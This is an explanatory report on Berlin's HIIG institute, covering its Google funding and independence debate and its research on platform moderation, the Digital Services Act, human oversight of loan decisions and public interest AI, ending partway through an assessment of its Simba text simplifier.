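# The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) and its work on artificial intelligence

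## The institute, its founders and its funders since 2011

The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG, from its German initials) is a research institute in Berlin that studies how digital technology and society shape each other. It describes itself as the first institute in Germany with this focus. Humboldt University, the Berlin University of the Arts and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center founded it with money from Google. The Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute in Hamburg, is a cooperation partner. HIIG has studied subjects ranging from data protection to the digitalisation of mid-sized firms, and since 2019 it has built up its work on artificial intelligence. The institute is small, with 36 people listed in its *Research Report 2025*, including student assistants and office staff.

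HIIG gives its founding year as 2011 in that report and as 2012 on *Financing*, its web page about its funders. Both are defensible, because the institute opened in October 2011 but the company that runs it entered the commercial register only on 28 March 2012, according to HIIG's transparency report for 2024.

In February 2011, before the academic partners had acted, Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, promised support for an institute in Berlin. In July, Google (2011) wrote on its Europe blog that four German research institutions had "agreed to join with us in founding the Institute". HIIG gives a slightly different account, in which the founding shareholders are the three Berlin institutions and Google is the donor whose pledge made the founding possible.

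### Who owns it and who runs it

HIIG is legally a non-profit limited company owned by a foundation, the Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft (Foundation for Internet and Society), which dates from January 2015.

The research directors decide what the institute studies. The transparency report for 2024 lists four: Jeanette Hofmann of the WZB, Thomas Schildhauer of the Berlin University of the Arts, Wolfgang Schulz of the Hans-Bredow-Institut and the University of Hamburg, and Björn Scheuermann of Darmstadt, who has the looser status of associated director. According to Google's blog post of July 2011, each of the three founding institutions supplied a director. By 2024, none of the listed directors was from Humboldt University. Ingolf Pernice, a founding director, has retired.

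The same four directors seem to be in office in late 2026. HIIG's September 2026 staff list includes Hofmann, Schulz and Scheuermann but not Schildhauer. However, the August version of HIIG's *Structure and organisation of the institute* still listed Schildhauer as an academic director, so the omission is weak evidence of a departure. Hofmann, the directors' elected speaker, represents the institute on scientific matters. Karina Preiß, the managing director, handles other matters.

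Schildhauer and Schulz also form the executive board of the foundation, so two of the people who direct the research also legally represent the institute's owner. The foundation's supervisory council (*Stifterrat*) appoints the executive board and advises it on strategy. Each of the three founding institutions has a seat on the council, as does GFI, the non-profit funding company through which Google gave its money. Three more seats go to people from academia, politics and society. Felix Streiter, managing director of the Carl Zeiss Foundation, has chaired the council since June 2024. Its members are unpaid.

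A scientific advisory board of outside academics reviews HIIG's research agenda. The board had nine members in 2024, from universities in places including Hong Kong and Princeton, and ten by September 2026. Niva Elkin-Koren of Tel Aviv University has chaired it since 2012. HIIG counts the board among the guarantees of its independence, though it met on only one day in 2024.

### Following the money

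Google initially committed 4.5 million euros for the first three years, or 1.5 million a year. The founders planned to look for other sponsors after that, according to the Associated Press article *Google to open research institute* (2011).

Google continued to fund HIIG after the first three years. In May 2019 HIIG announced another 4.5 million euros from GFI in the press release *Internet research in Germany supported by 4.5 Million* (2019). The money was meant to continue existing research programmes and to set up the AI & Society Lab, a unit for AI research and public exchange that later became the home of HIIG's work on public interest AI. Hofmann called the donation the concluding one from GFI and the basis for finding new partners. HIIG had 50 staff at the time. Neither this announcement nor the 2011 one includes a figure for what Google gave in the years between, so the two sums do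 not add up to Google's total.

In the 2019 press release, HIIG also wrote that about 50% of that year's budget came from funders other than Google and from project grants. HIIG (2025) later wrote that Google had "primarily funded" the institute until 2023. The two statements can be partly reconciled. If dozens of funders shared one half of the budget, Google could have supplied most of the other half and still been by far the largest funder. Google could also have been the main institutional funder throughout, because its donations paid for running the institute and for research of HIIG's own choosing, whereas most of the other half was presumably third-party funding for particular projects. But the 2025 wording cannot mean that Google paid for most of HIIG's work in every year to 2023, because its share had fallen to about half by 2019.

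Neither press release explains how a final grant in 2019 kept Google in first place for four more years. HIIG most likely spread the money out, at about a million euros a year.

In October 2025, three German foundations replaced Google as funders of HIIG. The Joachim Herz Foundation, Stiftung Mercator and the Foundation Science and Democracy together granted it four million euros. This was the first time that several foundations had jointly funded the institute itself rather than a project. HIIG names no main institutional funder for 2024, which fell between Google's funding and the foundations' grant. The 2025 research report describes the search for long-term funding as the year's major structural effort.

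The Mercator and Science and Democracy contracts run for four years, to September 2029. If the Joachim Herz grant has the same term, the three provide about a million euros a year, a third less than Google paid at the start, before adjusting for inflation. HIIG says it also raises around three million euros a year in third-party funding. On those figures, roughly three quarters of its income now depends on winning successive projects.

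The most recent detailed figures are in the appendix to the 2025 research report, which lists 17 grants totalling 2,407,709 euros. The list covers only confirmed grants, not the full budget, and omits the Joachim Herz money. Its "Funding 2024" column heading is probably left over from the previous edition, since several of the grants began in 2025. Only 175,038 euros of the total is institutional, and that is the Mercator and Science and Democracy money. These amounts look like a first quarterly instalment, because 87,500 euros a quarter for four years would make 1.4 million from each of the two. That would leave 1.2 million of the four million for Joachim Herz.

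The other 2.2 million euros is project money, somewhat less than the three million that HIIG gives as its usual figure. The largest single item is the Volkswagen Foundation's grant of 358,827 euros for Impact AI, a project that assesses AI systems already in use. Stiftung Mercator is clearly the largest funder, supplying 783,492 euros, or nearly a third of the total, through an institutional grant and two large project grants. Federal ministries supply about a fifth. Google, once the dominant funder, is not on the list, and HIIG now draws on a broader group.

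### The dispute over independence

Google's funding of the institute has raised doubts since it opened. Many Germans had already objected to pictures of their homes on Google's Street View service. *Online giant Google funds Internet institute in Berlin and why* (2011), a news article from the week after the opening, mentioned Street View and reported that some people questioned the company's motives. The Associated Press' *Google opens Internet research institute* (2011) described the donation as part of a recent push to invest in a country often critical of Google's practices. The likely worry was that a company expecting new rules on privacy and platforms has reasons to want friends among the scholars whom lawmakers will consult, and can gain them without asking for a particular finding.

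Google (2011) responded on its blog that day, writing that the institute was not a "Google Institute" and that the company would not interfere with the research. David Drummond, a senior Google executive, added that Google would have no exclusive claim to the results and that anyone could use them, according to the German trade magazine Kommune21.

In reply, HIIG points to its one-page set of fundraising principles, which is part of every funding agreement. Under these principles, funders have no influence on research or the choice of staff. HIIG publishes all results, decides how to publish them, and grants funders no right to exploit them. It also cites its advisory board, its research directors' posts at academic institutions, and an ombudsperson whom staff can approach about research practice.

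These rules are useful. The strongest is the duty to publish everything, because it removes the simplest way for a sponsor to suppress an unwelcome result. However, the rules cover only direct interference. They cannot stop a director from considering who decides on the next grant, and they don't settle how far funders may influence the choice of subjects. The AI & Society Lab came with a Google donation, and the research report describes Mercator's institutional grant as having a focus on "Democratic Change and Knowledge", now one of the institute's research areas. Neither case shows that a funder dictated the subject, and HIIG may well have proposed both. But money tied to a theme doesn't quite fit HIIG's description of its private funding as "non-earmarked".

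GFI's seat on the supervisory council of the institute's owner raises a more concrete issue. Sabine Frank, who directs government affairs and public policy for the German-speaking countries at Google Germany, held the seat in 2024. Frank's job is to represent Google's interests to governments, and the institute researches the Digital Services Act, the EU law that sets duties for online platforms, including Google's. That is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, regardless of how anyone handled it.

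The seat's influence is limited, since it is one of seven on the council. According to the transparency report, council members are not bound by instructions and must decide to the best of their knowledge and conscience. The council does not set the research agenda, but it chooses the executive board, whose two current members are research directors.

The seat also remained after Google's donations ended. Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft's *Committees*, the foundation's page about its boards, still listed Frank on the council in April 2026. That August, well over two years after Google stopped being the main funder, HIIG's structure page still provided for a GFI representative. HIIG now lists Google under "initial funding", which understates a role that by the institute's own account lasted twelve years. The end of the donations removed the most obvious source of pressure, but it also made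 the purpose of the seat less clear.

The evidence above does not show whether any of this changed what HIIG's researchers found. Showing that would take something like a comparison of HIIG's publications on matters affecting Google's interests with those of similar institutes that took no Google money, or a documented case of a dropped or softened study. Neither seems to have been published. The safeguards do not rule out influence either, because they come from HIIG itself and describe what ought to happen. The funding is relevant to anyone reading HIIG's work on platforms, but so far there is no specific reason to think any result is wrong.

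### The reorganisation of 2025 and the main outlets

The foundations' money came with a new structure. Until 2025 HIIG had three long-term research programmes, with a number of research groups alongside them, the AI & Society Lab among these. It now has four research focuses, three of them new and tied to the 2025 funding:

- *Democratic Change and Knowledge* deals with trust in facts and the place of scientific knowledge in democratic debate.
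- *New Technologies and the Future of Law* covers the legal side of AI systems and of quantum technologies.
- *Innovation, Entrepreneurship and Society* is about how companies can take responsibility for a sustainable digital transformation.
- *AI and Society*, the one focus that already existed, asks how to design and evaluate AI systems in the public interest. By September 2026 HIIG had renamed it "Societal Values, Transformation and AI". Theresa Züger heads its research.

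HIIG says it has published more than 500 scientific articles and 60 books since 2011, and it holds over 60 events a year. Its best-known publication is *Internet Policy Review*, a free, peer-reviewed journal on internet regulation. The *Digitaler Salon*, a monthly public discussion, has run since 2012. According to HIIG's *Digitaler Salon* (2026), the November 2026 edition was about whether German AI start-ups should join the race or depend on others. Since 2017, HIIG and Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education have brought speakers such as Manuel Castells and Shoshana Zuboff to a general audience through the lecture series *Making Sense of the Digital Society*.

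## Research and policy advice on platforms and automated decisions

HIIG began studying artificial intelligence largely through its work on platform governance, meaning the rules that online platforms set for users and that states set for platforms. The largest platforms had far more posts than people could check, so they had begun to enforce their rules with software. Anyone studying the rules therefore had to study the software too. HIIG's researchers later studied automated decisions in other areas, such as bank lending, and how governments talk about AI.

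### How platforms automate moderation

*Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) explains how moderation software works and what it cannot fix. It distinguishes two techniques that public debate tends to lump together as "AI". Christian Katzenbach, then at HIIG, wrote it with Gorwa and Binns, who were at Oxford.

The first is matching. Once someone identifies a forbidden file, the platform stores a short digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, and compares the hash of every new upload with the stored ones. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint, so adding a watermark would be enough to get a banned video through. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which capture features that people notice, such as shapes in an image or frequencies in a song, and still match after small edits. Because of this tolerance, a malicious user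 could alter a banned image until its hash matches that of a harmless picture, such as the Coca-Cola logo, and so trick the platform into blocking the harmless one.

Classification deals with content that nobody has seen before. People label a large set of examples, for example as offensive or not offensive, and a machine-learning model learns statistical patterns from them. The model then scores each new post by how likely it is to break a rule, and the platform decides whether to delete high-scoring posts, make them less visible or send them to a human moderator.

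Matching faced a major public test in March 2019, when a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Users tried to upload the video to Facebook about 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, and Facebook automatically blocked about 1.2 million of the uploads. It also added hashes of about 800 edited versions to a database it shares with other companies.

A matching system rarely misidentifies a file, but it cannot detect whether the person posting it is a fan, a reporter or a parodist. YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted material, has this weakness. A classifier, by contrast, can misclassify the content itself. Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for "toxicity", once rated the word "Arabs" as 63% toxic and "I love führer" as 3%.

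Better software would reduce such errors. But Gorwa and colleagues argue that automation worsens three political problems that accuracy alone does not solve:

- Moderation becomes more opaque. Users often cannot tell whether software had a part in removing their post, and outside auditors cannot inspect the databases.
- It can be unjust to some groups. Every classifier has to apply one definition of offence to everybody, so even a perfectly accurate one will remove more speech from some groups than from others.
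- It hides political choices. Facebook could boast of proactively removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda, but the figure leaves open who counts as a terrorist, and Facebook reported numbers only for ISIS and al-Qaeda.

The first two claims are well argued. The third is partly a forecast that people will stop arguing about speech rules once software enforces them quietly. This has not happened so far. The EU has since passed a major law on the subject, and the arguments have, if anything, intensified. The paper also relies on information that companies and journalists had made public, so it cannot establish how often these systems make mistakes.

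It has some bearing on HIIG's independence, since it criticises two Google systems by name and appeared while Google was the institute's main institutional funder.

### Platform rules and the Digital Services Act

When platforms change their rules, they replace the old version, which makes it hard to establish later what they once forbade. The Platform Governance Archive, which Katzenbach and colleagues published at HIIG in 2021, collects successive versions of the terms of service, community guidelines and privacy policies of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. It does not cover how moderators or software applied these rules.

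HIIG's more recent platform research is about the Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges the largest platforms to assess and report on the risks they create for society. The DSA Research Network has tracked how the law is applied since January 2024, with funding from Stiftung Mercator until the end of 2026. HIIG runs it with the Hans-Bredow-Institut (Leibniz-HBI), the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory and an international network of research centres, according to Leibniz-HBI's *DSA Research Network*.

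The DSA Research Network has a "circle of friends" that connects its researchers with people who enforce the Digital Services Act and people who lobby over it. HIIG's *Circle of Friends for the DSA Research Network* (2026) lists Benoît Loutrel of the French regulator ARCOM, Martijn Snoep of the Dutch regulator ACM, and campaigners from AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and HateAid. It also lists someone from Stiftung Mercator, which funds the network.

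The network's clearest criticism is of the platforms' own risk reports. John Albert, a legal scholar in Amsterdam and an associate researcher in the network, found problems with their timing, completeness, format and transparency. HIIG's *Making sense of the Digital Services Act*, an article of August 2026, concludes that if a platform describes its risks vaguely, nobody can judge whether its countermeasures fit them. This is useful for regulators because a platform can meet its duty to report without telling them much.

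HIIG makes larger claims in its 2025 research report, which credits the research group behind the network with showing that disinformation is a systemic risk and why platforms' algorithms tend towards polarisation. The report covers both results in one sentence, without figures or methods, and the effect of algorithms on polarisation is contested. The report also lists a separate "DSA-Study" among the group's projects, without results.

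### How governments imagine AI

Katzenbach and Jascha Bareis, another HIIG researcher, also studied the national AI strategies that many governments published from 2017 onwards. Their paper *Talking AI into Being* compares the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They read the documents closely as stories about the future, asking how each government presents AI and its own role.

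The four stories have much the same plot. Each government presents AI as an inevitable and hugely disruptive development, invokes a proud national past and an international race, and then offers its own leadership as the answer. The futures they promise differ widely, in line with the countries' politics and economies. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such stories partly come true because governments then put large sums behind them. Their comparison shows the similarity of the rhetoric well, but it is harder to establish from strategy papers that the rhetoric influences spending, since a government may write the story to fit a budget it had already planned.

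*The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, an open-access book that HIIG produced with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines how public debate and science fiction about military AI influence both the weapons that engineers build and the rules that states propose for them. HIIG stresses that these weapons already exist and describes automated targeting as a daily occurrence in current wars.

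### What to explain to the person affected

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, but it does not define the phrase. In 2022 Hadi Asghari and twelve co-authors, including lawyers and computer scientists, tried to define it in a primer for HIIG, *What to explain when explaining is difficult*.

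They argued that the law requires an explanation good enough for the person to contest the decision. A bank fails this test if it tells a rejected applicant only that an algorithm made the decision, or if it hands over pages of code. On the technical side, they found the word "logic" misleading, because the outcome also depends on which data the developers chose and what they built the system to do. They therefore wanted developers to document these choices from the start rather than rely on software that reconstructs a reason afterwards. They also wanted explanations for the advocacy groups that support affected people, because these groups can look for flaws in the whole system, while an individual sees only one result.

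The EU's Court of Justice later took a similar view of the individual's right. In case C-203/22, it required companies to describe the procedure "actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. The ruling supports the primer's reading of the law but is not evidence that the primer influenced the judges.

### Who decides on a loan?

Many laws call for a human in the loop, a person who reviews or can change an automated decision. HIIG's project *Human in the Loop?*, led by Wolfgang Schulz, examines when this person makes a difference. Stiftung Mercator is funding it from October 2023 to September 2027. According to the project's web page, it will include four case studies, the first three on consumer loans, content moderation and aviation.

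The loan study, reported in *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow et al., 2025), is the most fully documented. It covers German consumer loans of up to about a million euros. The team held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders. The others came from debt counselling, consumer protection, research, law, the credit agency Schufa and BaFin, the German financial regulator. The team used the transcripts to model all the people and systems involved in a loan decision, and used the model to work out what affects human judgement during the process.

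The process starts with an application, online or at a branch. The bank combines its own data, such as income and account history, with a score from an agency, usually Schufa. A program then applies the bank's rules and shows a green, yellow or red light. The interviewees said that these programs follow fixed if-then rules set by the bank's management and do not use machine learning.

The team's German report for the industry, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe*, contains the most detail on what happens next:

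| Light | Who handles the case | What that person sees | Room to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Front-desk adviser | The light. The adviser can look up the score and other data but rarely does | In effect none. The bank normally grants the loan |
| Red | Front-desk adviser | The same | In effect none, unless the adviser spots a special case or the customer asks for another look |
| Yellow | Risk analyst, after a non-binding recommendation from the adviser | The automated rating and all the other information the bank holds | Wide. The analyst can overrule the rating |

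In the clear cases, human review is mostly nominal. The customer talks to a person, but management made the decision when it set the rules. But a risk analyst typically decides only one or two yellow cases a day, which leaves time to check whether the information is plausible.

Advisers can also take a case out of the automated process. One described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension started. The payment easily covered the gap, but the program classed him as having no income and would have rejected him. Discretion can also hurt the customer. The same adviser recalled colleagues in the credit department refusing a seemingly sound business because the bank had once had a default in that industry.

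Züger and colleagues use these cases to extend a list of nine roles for humans in the loop, drawn up by the American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. They add handling special cases as a separate role. They also widen the "resilience" role, in which a person takes over when a machine breaks down, to include cases where the machine works properly but its result is uncertain.

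They also identify 14 factors that affect how well people and the system work together, seven concerning the people and seven the technology, plus outside pressures such as staff shortages. One factor is how well employees understand the program. Some understood it poorly, and advisers called it AI, while managers explained that it was not. Another is incentives. An employee whose bonus depends on loan volume has reason to take more risks than one judged on defaults. Banks also learn from only one type of error, because they notice when a borrower fails to repay but never find out that a rejected applicant would have repaid.

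### How far the loan study goes

The study is convincing on how the process works, because people from several lenders and from outside the banks described it. Its larger conclusion, that human knowledge is "indispensable", is less convincing because the team did not observe any loan decisions or compare how loans turned out with and without human intervention. They acknowledge that such a comparison was beyond the study. They also don't report what share of applications turn yellow. People would decide far more in this system if that share were 40% than if it were 5%.

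The examples also come from fewer people than the conference paper suggests. It attributes the stories about the severance payment, the distrusted industry and a mortgage for parents on leave variously to an "internal banking expert" and a "business customer advisor". In the German report, all three come from the same man at HypoVereinsbank, who looks after business customers, although the study is about consumer loans. Other advisers also reported handling special cases manually, so the practice seems real, but it is not known how common it is.

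In its 2025 research report, HIIG concludes from the first two case studies that oversight depends less on technical features than on institutional accountability and people's scope to intervene. This fits the loan study, where the adviser lacks authority, a problem that no improvement to the screen would solve. But the interviews produced an unweighted list of factors, so the ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement.

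### Oversight in law

Whether human review is nominal also matters in law, because the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In the Schufa case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Züger and colleagues read the ruling more broadly, as covering any process in which a person simply accepts the machine's recommendation. If they are right, many green and red cases are legally automated decisions even though an adviser is involved. Such decisions can still be lawful, for example with the customer's explicit consent, but the customer can then demand a human review.

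The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too readily, and override them. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and the Act's other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

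Even then, the duty may not apply to the programs in the loan study, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. That would be odd, since an adviser has no more control over a simple rule than over a neural network. Züger and colleagues sensibly advise banks to train their staff whichever kind of system they use.

For now, the revised Consumer Credit Directive is more relevant to borrowers. Its rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, entitle consumers to a clear explanation and to human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by processing personal data automatically. They also forbid discrimination. The report's main proposal to lawmakers builds on this ban by extending Germany's General Equal Treatment Act to consumer credit. The act rarely covers loans now, because it applies mainly to mass transactions in which the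 individual customer doesn't matter, whereas lenders check each customer's credit. The extension would ease the burden of proof for rejected applicants and let anti-discrimination associations support them in court.

Under the other proposals, banks and credit agencies would explain their criteria in plain language, help consumers understand them, and design forms that leave room for unusual circumstances, with a person available to help. Züger and colleagues add that machines in other fields should be able to refer cases to a human when their results are uncertain. This is the most transferable idea in the study, but it works only if the machine can detect that uncertainty. In the severance case, the machine would probably have given a red rating with high confidence and so would not have referred the case to a human.

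### What became of the advice

HIIG has taken its second case study, on content moderation, furthest into policy. After three rounds of talks with experts from academia, industry and civil society in spring 2025, the team wrote a code of conduct, *Strengthening Trust*. It sets out obligations for designing semi-automated moderation and covers moderators' safety and autonomy as well as users' rights. In November 2025 the researchers presented it in Vienna to the content moderation working group of the European Board for Digital Services, where national DSA regulators coordinate. HIIG reports that regulators from ten member states heard the results. In May 2026 the team also gave a talk at Germany's federal digital ministry. The project has had good access to regulators and ministry officials, but there is no documented case of a regulator or platform adopting the code.

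HIIG had a more formal role in the federal government's Third Engagement Report (2020). The government wanted an expert account of how young people volunteer and campaign in a digital society. HIIG's research director, Jeanette Hofmann, chaired the expert commission, and HIIG ran the office that supported it. The government sent the report to parliament with its own response, but it is hard to trace any particular measure to the report, and harder still to credit HIIG with one, because the findings were the commission's.

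*The Ethics of Digitalisation*, a project of HIIG and partner institutes abroad, began in 2020 under the patronage of Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, which drew attention to it but did not commit the government to anything. The project brought together young researchers from several countries to write proposals for turning ethical principles into practice. In a policy brief on content moderation, Cowls, Darius and colleagues called for an ombudsperson to protect freedom of expression on platforms and for a public debate about how moderation systems should work. The DSA later gave users new ways to challenge a platform's decisions but did not create the proposed ombudsperson, and many other groups were asking for better redress at the time.

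On 13 October 2020, HIIG held a roundtable with the European Commission's Representation in Germany on how more women could take part in designing AI. HIIG's *AI & Society Lab* says that 20 people from research, business, politics and civil society contributed to the resulting position paper. The paper documents their demands, but no EU or German measure is known to have come from it. Ministries have also commissioned advice directly from HIIG, including recommendations on supporting public interest AI for the Civic Coding initiative.

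The newest of these projects is a pilot with GIZ, the German development agency, to build AI capacity. Through the pilot, HIIG is joining a global network of centres that share knowledge on building AI skills, according to its *Societal Values, Transformation and Artificial Intelligence*. HIIG and GIZ held a joint event in Berlin on 2 December 2025, but it is too early to expect an effect on policy.

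## Public interest AI: definition, prototypes and recommendations

HIIG launched the AI & Society Lab in 2020 with help from a 2019 Google grant. The Lab's job is to connect researchers with industry and civil society, according to *Theresa Züger, Dr*, HIIG's staff profile of the Lab's head. It does this mainly through workshops, public events and media projects. It also offers teaching materials, which HIIG lists as a card game about AI systems in use, an open-source demonstration of face recognition, and fairness booklets called *Feels Fair?*.

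Züger also led the research group Public Interest AI, which the federal research ministry funded from October 2020 to September 2024. Her final report to the ministry, *Abschlussbericht "Public Interest AI"*, says the original aim was to develop a concept of the public interest that people could apply in practice. HIIG's project page, *Public Interest AI*, defines the term as AI whose development and use mainly benefit society as a whole rather than serve profit or private interests.

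Two of the group's three doctoral projects produced the prototypes described below. In the third, Judith Faßbender studied how the people concerned can help govern the data behind AI. The planned result was a catalogue of reusable solutions, like the design patterns that architects use.

### The case against "AI for good"

Züger and Hadi Asghari, another member of the group, developed the theory of public interest AI in a paper that first appeared in 2022. By then many organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI, with principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Züger and Asghari agree with most of these principles but doubt that they can bind anyone. The guidelines place responsibility on engineers and seldom address whether a task should be automated at all.

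A system can also satisfy a principle and still do harm. In their example, Facebook's news feed would be unbiased in the technical sense if it showed misinformation to every group in equal amounts, but society would be no better off.

Projects labelled "AI for good" often have no standard to be judged against. Züger and Asghari (2024) write in *Introduction to the special issue on AI systems for the public interest* that many developers relied on a "gut feeling" that they were contributing to society, and that some gave no definition of the public interest because no universal one exists. Without stated reasons, a project's claim to contribute to society is hard to dispute.

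Züger and Asghari draw on political theory to work around the missing definition. They start from Barry Bozeman, who describes the public interest as the outcomes that best serve a community's long-run survival and well-being. Bozeman and the philosopher Virginia Held both hold that people have to work out what this means case by case, by giving and weighing reasons. Züger and Asghari also adopt the legal scholar Mike Feintuck's idea that equality between citizens is the core of the public interest in law. They take their method from John Dewey, who proposed open debate among people willing to change their minds. The resulting theory is more about how to decide on an AI system than about which values to build into it.

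### The conditions

The paper sets five conditions for an AI system to count as serving the public interest:

1. **Public justification for the AI system.** Whoever wants to use the system must explain to fellow citizens what problem it addresses and why AI is better than the alternatives. The reasons must rest on something the public shares, such as constitutional rights, and profit cannot be the main objective.
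2. **An emphasis on equality.** The system must at least not undermine equality and human rights, and should advance them. This includes its effect on who holds power.
3. **Deliberation/co-design process.** The people concerned must have a say in the design. They include users, people whose data trained the system, and anyone affected by decisions based on it.
4. **Technical safeguards.** These cover data quality and accuracy, privacy, and safety and security.
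5. **Openness to validation.** Outsiders must be able to check the system and its results against the justification. They also need a direct line to someone who can change it or shut it down.

The paper had treated sustainability as a matter of equality between generations, and HIIG later added it as a condition. HIIG's *When does an AI serve the public interest?* already listed it as the sixth condition in December 2022, when it announced the group's website, publicinterest.ai.

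Züger and Asghari apply the five conditions to two cases. One is SyRI, a system the Dutch social affairs ministry used from 2014 to 2019 to look for welfare and tax fraud. It combined many sources of personal data and mainly targeted poor neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life. Nobody in the case disputed that detecting fraud is in the public interest, but in Züger and Asghari's view SyRI failed every condition. It did not detect fraud, so it invaded people's privacy for no public benefit. The ministry also kept its workings secret from the citizens and researchers who might have found the faults earlier.

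The other case, UNICEF's Project Connect, uses image recognition to find school buildings in satellite pictures, so that governments and others can see which schools lack internet access. By the time of the paper it had added accurate locations for 23,100 schools in eight countries. Züger and Asghari consider it a success because its aim serves equality, mapping so much land by other methods would take more resources, and the project publishes its data.

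These cases illustrate the framework but barely test it, because a court had already ruled against SyRI. Project Connect is more revealing. Züger and Asghari regard deliberation as the only way to identify the public interest, yet they admit that it is hard to tell whether affected citizens can engage meaningfully with the project. They credit it for publishing detailed information and contact addresses. If that is enough to meet the third condition, the condition is much less demanding than it sounds.

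Other researchers have used the conditions. *Reconciling Governmental Use of Online Targeting With Democracy* (2023) applies them to governments that aim online messages at selected groups of citizens. In its version, the privacy safeguard includes informed consent from everyone whose data the system uses. This is stricter than the original condition of compliance with privacy law, which often allows data use without consent. In the HIIG blog post *Public Interest AI* (2023), Züger mentions a Wikimedia study that was using the group's ideas to assess federal data projects.

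### Who decides what the public interest is?

Züger and Asghari argue that the public concerned should decide what serves the public interest, and that no team of developers can decide this alone, however ethical or diverse the team is. But they leave it to the project's initiators to determine first who this public is, so the initiators choose who will examine their own claim to serve the public interest.

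Leaving the decision to elected politicians would not solve the problem either, since both houses of the Dutch parliament had approved SyRI. The framework also has no rule for cases in which people deliberate and still disagree. Züger and Asghari concede that they do not know how much participation is enough. They also repeat a warning from Mona Sloane and colleagues about "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for show.

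Some of the best answers came from other scholars, in a special issue of HIIG's journal *Internet Policy Review* that Züger and Asghari edited in September 2024. In it, Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor argue that the public must be able to contest decisions collectively, outside any consultation. This requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent sources of information. The proposal has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the developer inviting the public to take part.

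Margaret Warthon examines a conflict within the public interest. Officials may refuse to explain an automated decision, arguing that secrecy stops people from gaming the system. The Dutch government made this argument for SyRI, and the court rejected it. Warthon wants officials to show that any such restriction is proportionate.

Another, older objection is that "public interest" is too vague to be useful. Züger and Asghari reply that vagueness lets each generation redefine the idea, and that the same objection would rule out justice and democracy. This works as a defence of a political ideal but is less persuasive for a test meant to separate good software projects from bad ones. For that purpose, the framework depends on its five conditions being specific enough.

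### Can a commercial system qualify?

A system that mainly serves profit cannot qualify as public interest AI, even if it is harmless, follows ethical guidelines and benefits society. Züger and Asghari acknowledge that some scholars, such as Timo Meynhardt, see profitability as a contribution to the public interest. They respond by pointing to market failures, including monopoly pricing and pollution.

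Those examples prove that profit and the public interest can diverge, but that is not enough to justify the rule. A company might consult its users, open its code and sell something that helps many people. Whether it qualifies would then depend on its main motive, which outsiders can hardly verify. The rule does allow for non-profit companies and for commons, which are resources that a community runs jointly. Commercial partners are also acceptable, since Project Connect works with mobile network operators.

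The rule excluding profit is easier to defend as a way to protect the label. In *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024), the two professors fear that "public interest AI" could become a marketing term, because companies' goals don't match the aspiration. Excluding profit would not remove every problem, though. AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* criticises projects under this label that enable public institutions to copy industry trends, for instance by training large language models for European languages.

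Two opinion pieces in the special issue go further. Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses argue that regulators should focus on the environments in which developers produce AI services, which a few companies control. Rainer Rehak argues that sustainable AI cannot exist under today's conditions. As editors, Züger and Asghari welcomed both as legitimate positions and said that they might personally be "somewhat more optimistic". Their response is generous but doesn't answer the arguments. If Balayn and Gürses are right, a project could meet all the conditions and still depend on the companies it is meant to offer an alternative to.

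### Simba, a simplifier for German texts

HIIG's own prototype, Simba, has some of this dependence because it runs on a model from Meta. It rewrites German texts in simpler language. Freya Hewett, a computational linguist, developed it for people with learning difficulties and people learning German, among others. HIIG released it free of charge on 9 September 2024, according to its announcement, *Simba* (2024).

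Simba consists of a web app that simplifies text users paste in and a browser extension that summarises the page they are reading. Both shorten sentences, replace long words and add explanations. The extension can also highlight difficult words and show definitions from Hurraki, a dictionary in easy German. The team further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on German newspaper articles.

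HIIG says it evaluated the model on news articles too, and that Simba therefore works better on news than on other texts. This limit is awkward because Hewett's main examples of needlessly difficult writing were the websites of government bodies and educational and scientific institutions. The launch announcement contains no evaluation figures, so it is hard to say how much worse Simba performs on official forms.

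The extension reads only the first 2,600 words of a page, according to HIIG's instructions. More seriously, Simba can invent facts. HIIG advises users to compare the summary with the original, but people who need a simplified text often cannot do this.

Few people seem to use the extension. HIIG's *Simba Text Assistant* listing for Firefox showed 13 users, and Chromeboard's *Simba Text Assistant* (2024) showed 33 for Chrome. Both figures are snapshots, and the Chrome figure is for a version that predates the launch. Neither includes users of the web app, which may be more popular. HIIG still presents Simba on the Lab's website, and its instructions still describe the app as in testing. Hewett has since left the institute's staff.

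Simba is a good case for trying out the conditions, because the same group wrote the conditions and built the tool:

| Condition | In Simba's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public justification | Complicated websites exclude many readers, and similar German tools cost money | Free general-purpose chatbots could already simplify texts in 2024 |
| Equality | It is for readers whom most websites neglect | Its errors fall on people who are less able to spot them |
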